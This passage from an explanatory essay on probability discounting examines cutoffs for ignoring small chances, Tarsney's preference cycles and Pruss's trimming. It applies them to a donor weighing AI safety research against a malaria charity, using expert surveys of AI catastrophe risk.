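A is better than B, because its 2% chance is just large enough to count and is worth $20. B is better than C, because C's 1% chance of $1,000 doesn't count. But C is better than A. In this comparison, the numbers 1 and 2 give different pairs of prizes, so they are separate cases with a 1% chance each. The person ignores both, and C pays a dollar more for every other number. If the person considers all three options together, the cycle disappears and B is the best. The person would then choose A over B when only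 those two were available, but B once somebody added C.

A lower cutoff does not prevent cycles, as an argument of Tarsney's shows. Suppose somebody has a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and is sure to live another 20,001 days. They hold a lottery with 20,000 tickets and make one trade for each ticket before the draw. Every trade adds a day to their life whichever ticket comes up, but takes away 20,001 days if it is the ticket for that trade:

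| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20,001 | 20,001 | 20,001 | 20,001 |
| After 1 trade | 1 | 20,002 | 20,002 | 20,002 |
| After 2 trades | 2 | 2 | 20,003 | 20,003 |
| After 20,000 trades | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Each loss has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening, so the person ignores it and accepts the trade to gain the extra day. At the end they have 20,000 days for certain, one fewer than they started with. They prefer each position to the one before it, but they also prefer the first to the last.

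With a cutoff of 1 in a quadrillion, the same argument requires at least a quadrillion trades. At one trade a second, that would take about 32 million years, so a low cutoff protects people from being exploited in practice. Tarsney accepts that this makes the problem less severe but still considers cyclic preferences a very serious flaw. The only alternative is to refuse one of the trades, which means letting a small difference in probability outweigh a sure gain. If the gain were much larger than a day, and the possible loss proportionally larger, this would be the kind of choice the person wanted to avoid. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism could decline to rank some of these options instead of always preferring the sure gain.

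### The same number under different rules

Since neither half of the dilemma depends on the size of the cutoff, a better estimate of the right number wouldn't solve it. The number also has different effects under different rules. The table applies one cutoff to the five-outcome example and another to the St. Petersburg game:

| Rule | Five outcomes, cutoff of 5% | St. Petersburg game, cutoff of 1 in 10,000 |
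|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 284.10 | no limit |
| Naive Discounting | 4.32 | $13.00 |
| Tail Discounting | 4.44 | $13.36 |
| Pruss's trimming | 303.90 | $16.00 |

The rule makes little difference in the coin game but a large one in the five-outcome example. Pruss's method trims half the cutoff, 2.5%, from each end of the distribution. The best outcome has a 3% chance, so its value stays at 10,000. The worst outcome has only a 2% chance, so its value rises from −1,000 to −10, which makes the option worth more than it would be with no cutoff.

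Even two versions of Pruss's own method need different cutoffs to give the same results. In *More on discounting small probabilities* (2022), Pruss shows that rounding can give the same results as trimming. Rounding treats events with probabilities below the cutoff as impossible and events with probabilities close enough to one as certain. The cutoff for trimming has to be twice as large, because rounding applies the full cutoff at each end.

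The historical figures differ even more in what they measure. Buffon's is one man's chance of dying in a day, and Condorcet's is the difference between the risks of death at two ages. Monton's comes from a run of coin tosses, and Borel's terrestrial figure is a chance per person. None was meant as the size of a tail. Under Buffon's cutoff, the man who crosses the busy road without looking may ignore the danger each time. If he applied the same 1 in 10,000 to the tails of his whole life, he would have to count nearly all of the danger, because the crossings together have a 97% chance of killing him. We therefore can't tell which of two cutoffs is stricter just by comparing the numbers.

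## How the verdict on AI risk changes with the cutoff

Kosonen applies probability discounting to a donor called Shivani, who has $10,000 and is choosing between a malaria charity and research on AI safety, which aims to prevent powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Whether the research has any value under discounting depends on her cutoff and on which probability she compares with it. She could use the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, the amount by which a large research programme would lower that chance, or the much smaller amount by which her own donation would lower it. On Kosonen's figures, the chance of a catastrophe is ten million times larger than the reduction from her donation, and several proposed cutoffs lie between the two.

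### How likely is a catastrophe?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group collected the answers in December 2024 from people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. The survey asked how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less.

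These figures are a rough guide at best. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Answers about timing also varied greatly with the wording of the question. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

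AI Impacts defends its question about extinction in its *FAQ*. Four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, and 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end of the survey, so few can have dropped out in annoyance. Neither result shows how the people who never replied would have answered.

Critics also object to asking about extinction directly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made this objection after an earlier round of the survey. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers mostly mention more immediate problems when they describe their worries in their own words. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers mentioned by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results don't contradict the survey, because a person can give extinction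 a 5% chance and still worry more about a more likely harm.

Forecasts of a somewhat different event give lower numbers. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

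| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This event includes disasters that most people survive, so the probability of extinction must be lower than these figures. But the event excludes a permanent loss of human power without mass deaths, which the AI Impacts question includes.

Individual estimates vary far more than the medians. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Hanania describes a 2022 chart on which experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%.

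Suppose Shivani accepts only the lowest figure on that chart, 1 in 1,000. It is still ten times Buffon's cutoff, 145 times Condorcet's and 2 trillion times Monton's. The only proposed figures at least this high are Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1 in 32, which described one imagined gambler, and Buffon's separate 1 in 1,000, which was for sums of money. So no cutoff proposed for serious dangers would exclude even this low estimate.

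Even if Shivani thinks the experts are guessing, giving just a 1% chance that they are right about a 10% risk adds 0.1 percentage points to her own estimate. To get below Buffon's cutoff, she would have to give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are right, and also be nearly certain that there is no danger if they are wrong.

Under Naive Discounting with Buffon's cutoff, she could still ignore the danger by listing each year of the century separately, since each year's share of the 0.1% is only 1 in 100,000. Kosonen thinks any acceptable way of dividing outcomes must avoid this, as Tail Discounting usually does.

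### What a billion dollars might change

A danger can be far above the cutoff while the part of it that someone can remove is far below. Kosonen estimated that part in 2022, using two inputs from Greaves and MacAskill:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the next hundred years is 0.1%, which Kosonen calls very conservative.
2. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut this risk by 1% of its size.
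3. The billion therefore lowers the probability by 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5, or 1 in 100,000.
4. Shivani's $10,000 is a 1 in 100,000 share of the billion. If she achieves the same share of the effect, she lowers the probability by 10^-10, or 1 in 10 billion.

The billion-dollar programme's probability is a tenth of Buffon's cutoff but above Condorcet's. The probability for Shivani's donation is far below both. It is also below the figure of 1 in 2.8 billion that a 1% ignored-risk budget gave for a lifetime of decisions, though by a factor of less than four. It is 200,000 times Monton's cutoff.

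These comparisons apply the cutoff to the difference that the money makes. To do this, Kosonen divides the future into three states:

| State | Probability | If Shivani donates | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.1% | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | no catastrophe | catastrophe |
| 3 | about 99.9% | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |

If her cutoff is above 1 in 10 billion, she ignores the second state. Her money makes no difference in the other two states, so the donation is worth nothing and she should give to the malaria charity. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and describes it in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* as the strongest of three arguments from small probabilities against prioritizing the far future.

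A rule that ignores improbable outcomes, instead of improbable states, gives the opposite verdict. If the catastrophe is treated as one outcome, its probability is about 0.1% whether she donates or not. This is above every cutoff she might use, even Buffon's, so the reduction of 1 in 10 billion counts in full. Anyone who wants to dismiss small donations therefore has to apply the cutoff to differences in probability.

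Kosonen finds the same problems with dividing states as with dividing outcomes. The choice of three states is arbitrary, and if Shivani treated each way an AI catastrophe could happen as a separate state, she might ignore her donation's effect even when it was likely to make a difference. Grouping states by the value of their outcomes can again make her choose the worse of two options.

### The spending needed to reach each cutoff

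If the reduction in risk is proportional to the money spent, Kosonen's figures imply that each dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10^-14. Dividing a cutoff by this number gives the smallest contribution, in dollars, that the cutoff would not exclude. The last column repeats the calculation for a 5% risk, which was the median in the 2023 survey and is fifty times Kosonen's figure.

| Cutoff | Spending needed if the risk is 0.1% | Spending needed if the risk is 5% |
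|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $690 million | $14 million |
| 1 in a million | $100 million | $2 million |
| Lifetime of decisions, 1 in 2.8 billion | $36,000 | $710 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents | a tenth of a cent |

In the middle of the table, who has a reason to donate depends on the cutoff. With the lifetime figure and a 5% risk, a person with ordinary savings can donate enough to pass the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, only a foundation, a government or a very rich person can. Kosonen notes that some people might pass a higher cutoff by working on the problem themselves instead of donating.

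The assumption of proportional effects is least plausible for very small and very large amounts. Five cents can't hire anybody, so it could matter only by bringing a project's funds up to the amount needed to go ahead. If the project needs $1 million and nobody knows how much others will give, $10,000 has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of completing the sum, so the effect is still about proportional on average. With very large amounts, the first billion probably pays for the most promising research and the tenth for less promising work. If the risk is 0.1%, reaching Buffon's cutoff requires removing a tenth of it, which would then take more than $10 billion.

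### How weak is the evidence for the 1%?

The relative reduction of 1% per billion dollars matters as much as the catastrophe estimate, but has much weaker support. Thousands of researchers have at least given an opinion about the risk. For the reduction, Kosonen relies on Greaves and MacAskill's judgement that 1% is a plausible minimum. That judgement isn't based on any measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the reduction. Researchers can count the flaws they find in AI systems, but without a record of catastrophes they can't learn how many of those flaws would have led to one.

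The figure could be wrong in either direction. A billion dollars, spent well, might produce a method that makes AI systems much easier to control. It might also fund research that turns out to be irrelevant, or that brings dangerous systems into use sooner by making them easier to sell. If the true reduction is 0.01% instead of 1%, every sum in the table is a hundred times larger. The lifetime figure then requires $3.6 million at a risk of 0.1%, but Monton's cutoff requires only $5.

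The money also reduces the risk as it stands when people spend it, and AI has changed a great deal since 2022. In the 2016 survey that Kosonen used, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, the date had moved nineteen years closer. Having less time could make early research more urgent, or it could leave too little time for the research to work.

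### Asteroids and pandemics

Asteroid detection has much better evidence behind it and a far smaller effect. The chance of extinction from an asteroid in the next hundred years is as low as 1 in 15 billion because astronomers have already searched at least 99% of the sky for asteroids of 10 km or more. Finding the rest would cost at most $1.2 billion, and Kosonen assumes that this would reduce the extinction risk by 5%. A donation of $10,000 then achieves

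1/(15 × 10^9) × 0.05 × 10,000/(1.2 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^-17,

which is about eighteen times too small even for Monton's cutoff. A donor would have to give around $180,000 to reach it.

Kosonen makes the same estimate for strengthening healthcare systems against pandemics. The table compares the three causes.

| Cause | Cost of the programme | Reduction from the whole programme | Reduction from $10,000 |
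|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | about 1 in 50 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | about 1 in 33 quadrillion |

With Monton's cutoff, Shivani may give to AI safety or pandemic prevention but not to asteroid detection. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, she would ignore the entire pandemic programme, although it costs 250 times as much as the AI one. The asteroid programme also falls below the lifetime figure, and would do so even if it removed all the danger from asteroids, because that danger is smaller than 1 in 2.8 billion.

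Searching for asteroids could once be worthwhile even for someone with a cutoff. By an estimate that Kosonen cites, NASA's Spaceguard Survey reduced extinction risk by at least 1 in 2 quadrillion for every $100 it spent, which is exactly Monton's cutoff. At that rate, $10,000 bought a reduction a hundred times larger than the cutoff. Because the search succeeded, the same sum now buys a reduction below the cutoff.

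### Counting what donors achieve together

Shivani is one of many people who might pay for AI safety. If 100,000 donors each give $10,000, they together give $1 billion and reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, although each of them may have dismissed the research as worthless. Kosonen argues that because of such cases, like the one with many asteroid-defence systems, supporters of a cutoff must consider the chance that a whole group makes a difference, a principle called Collective Difference-Making.

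Kosonen argues that a cutoff gives no good reason to dismiss AI safety, whether or not people should count what the group achieves. If they should, the donors together have a large enough chance of preventing a catastrophe that Shivani shouldn't ignore her part in it. If they shouldn't, people who use a cutoff will let disasters happen that they could easily have prevented together, which makes probability discounting implausible.

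The first branch depends on the cutoff more than Kosonen's conclusion suggests. A risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 is above Condorcet's cutoff but below Buffon's. With Buffon's cutoff and a risk of 0.1%, the group can ignore the effect of its billion dollars, just as Shivani ignores the effect of her ten thousand. Considering the group's combined effect then changes the verdict only if the group has $10 billion to spend or the risk is at least 1%. Kosonen does say the inputs are conservative, and with a 5% risk the billion dollars achieves a reduction of 1 in 2,000, which is above every cutoff in the table.

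One possible reason for counting the group is the view, held by some philosophers, that groups, like individuals, have reasons to make things better, and that each member then has a reason to do their part. Another is Julia Nefsky's argument that an act can help to cause an outcome without making the difference to whether it happens. A vote helps if the result is still open and may depend on whether enough people vote the right way, even if that vote doesn't decide the election. Donations to AI safety seem to meet these conditions, since we don't yet know whether there will be a catastrophe or whether enough people will work to prevent it. But Kosonen doubts that Nefsky would extend the view to people who each have a small independent chance of success, and some research projects are more like that.

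A commenter on *Summary*, an online outline of Kosonen's paper, objects that Shivani controls only her own act. If what matters is how well people's lives go, she should compare the likely results of the options she has. A world in which 100,000 people donate isn't one of those options, since she can't make the others give. The commenter asks why somebody who doesn't choose what everyone follows should care that a rule would have the best results if everyone followed it. Following the rule could even lead to worse results by Shivani's own standards.

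I think this is right about Shivani's options, but it doesn't justify ignoring her donation. Even if the others have already decided what to give, her $10,000 still lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about 1 in 10 billion, whatever she thinks about groups. Someone who maximizes expected utility counts that reduction without considering the group. Shivani considers the group only because her cutoff makes her treat her own effect as zero.

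The same difficulty arises for a single funder. A foundation with a billion dollars could pay for the whole programme with one grant, which passes Condorcet's cutoff, or with 100,000 grants of $10,000, which all fail it. The objection about other people's choices doesn't apply here, because one organization controls all the money. If the foundation judged each grant separately, it would refuse all of them, yet it would approve the same projects as a package. To avoid this, it has to add up its own grants. Otherwise its verdict on AI risk would depend on how it divided its budget.

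### What is at stake once a donation counts

AI safety can pass the cutoff and still be the worse choice. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 given to the malaria charity saves 2.5 lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, reducing its probability by 1 in 10 billion saves 0.8 lives on average, so the malaria charity does better. With a 5% risk, the same donation saves 40 lives on average, and AI safety does better even without counting future generations.

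At the lower risk, the case for AI safety depends on future people. Kosonen calculates that AI safety beats the malaria charity if preventing the catastrophe would allow at least 25 billion more people to live. Reaching that number doesn't require settling other planets or creating digital minds, which the largest estimates of the future population rely on and which a cutoff might exclude as too improbable. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, 25 billion more people would live in the 182 or so years after the coming century. If humanity lasted another 87,000 years on Earth, a figure based on the rate of natural extinction risks, there would be 12 trillion more people.

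The main difficulty is whether humanity would last very long after surviving AI. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that a higher risk leaves more to gain from reducing it, but also makes the future shorter. If the risk is the same in every century, these two effects cancel out, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth only f times the value of one century, however high the risk is. To get an enormous value, one has to accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay low for a very long time.

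Kosonen discusses this model in a note. A century of human life at the assumed population contains about 14 billion lives. On the 2022 figures, Shivani's $10,000 cuts the risk by a relative 1 in 10 million, which is worth about 1,400 lives. The model removes the astronomical numbers, but her donation is still worth several hundred times as much as one to the malaria charity. This result depends on the doubtful assumption that a billion dollars would cut the risk by a relative 1%.

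### Thorstad's multiplied claims

People who rely on small probabilities of a vast future often say that critics have shown only that the time of perils is unlikely, and that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". His more general objection is that they assume their claim deserves a probability of at least 1% without giving much evidence for it. A detailed claim about the distant future combines many claims, and the probability that all of them are true may be far below 1%.

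The table shows how many independent claims it takes for their combined probability to fall below each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Each claim 90% likely | Each claim 50% likely | Each claim 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 88 | 14 | 5 |
| Condorcet | 113 | 18 | 6 |
| Lifetime of decisions | 207 | 32 | 10 |
| Monton | 335 | 51 | 16 |

If low risk in each future century is a separate claim, the probability that all these claims are true falls below any cutoff when the future is long enough. For example, if each century independently has a 90% chance of being safe, the chance of a thousand safe centuries in a row is about 2 × 10^-46.

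Multiplying the probabilities this way is correct only if the claims are independent, and claims about successive centuries probably aren't. Whatever makes one century safe, such as settlements on several planets or lasting control over dangerous technology, would probably protect the next one too. People's desire to avoid disasters is also unlikely to change from one century to the next. If there is a 1% chance that such a protection will arise and last, the chance of a long safe future is at least 1%, however many centuries it contains.

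Richard Yetter Chappell, the philosopher whose argument Thorstad was criticizing, answered that Thorstad had misread it. Chappell was arguing that a person who is unsure which model of the future is correct should give some weight to each credible one. He wasn't trying to show that the time of perils hypothesis deserves a probability of 1%. On his view, a critic has to show that the hypothesis has a negligible probability, not just that it is probably false. Thorstad replied that academic readers can judge the probability for themselves, and that anyone who makes a surprising claim has to support it.

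They disagree about what to assume when there is little evidence. Thorstad is right that calling something possible doesn't justify giving it a probability of 1%. But a probability below Monton's cutoff also needs justification, and multiplying many probabilities together provides it only if we are nearly certain that the multiplication is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the claims are either all true or all false together, and that in this case they have a 1% chance of being true. This alone makes the probability that they are all true at least 1 in 100,000, far above the product. Ord and colleagues' argument about reports that may be wrong also applies here.

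Shivani's donation leads to a vast future only if it prevents a catastrophe and the claims about that future are true, so the two probabilities have to be combined. If her donation reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, the combined probability is above Monton's cutoff as long as the claims have at least a 1 in 200,000 chance of all being true. At most seventeen independent claims at even odds would meet that condition. If her cutoff is the lifetime figure or higher, she ignores the vast future however probable the claims are, because her chance of preventing a catastrophe is below that cutoff.

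An argument against a vast future doesn't make the catastrophe unlikely. Someone who expects humanity to last only another hundred years can still want to protect the 8 billion people alive now. With Kosonen's 0.1%, the billion-dollar programme saves 80,000 of them on average, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the malaria charity's cost per life saved, but a tiny fraction of the $10 million that American regulators would pay.

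### Which verdicts depend on the cutoff?

We can also start from a cutoff and calculate how likely a catastrophe must be before the spending counts, rather than starting from an estimate of the risk as we have so far. The table keeps the assumption that a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk.

| Cutoff | Risk needed for the $1 billion programme to count | Risk needed for a $10,000 donation to count |
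|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1% | more than certainty |
| Condorcet | 0.07% | more than certainty |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | more than certainty |
| Lifetime of decisions | 1 in 28 million | 0.36% |
| Monton | 1 in 20 trillion | 1 in 200 million |

For the billion-dollar programme, the choice of cutoff matters only to people sceptical about the risk. About three-quarters of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or more, so for them the programme counts under every cutoff in the table. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, Buffon's cutoff gives a different verdict from the others.

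For Shivani, the cutoff usually matters more than the size of the risk. If she judges her donation on its own and uses one of the three highest cutoffs, it counts for nothing even if she is sure that a catastrophe is coming, because removing one ten-millionth of a certain disaster lowers its probability by only 1 in 10 million. With Monton's cutoff, the donation counts under every estimate quoted here. The surveys could change her mind only in the case of the lifetime figure, since 0.36% lies between Kosonen's conservative estimate and the answers most researchers gave.

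These verdicts also depend on the assumption that a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk. If it removes only 0.1%, the programme counts under Buffon's cutoff only if the risk is at least 10%, the median in the latest survey. Shivani's donation then counts only if the risk is at least 3.6% under the lifetime figure, or 1 in 20 million under Monton's.
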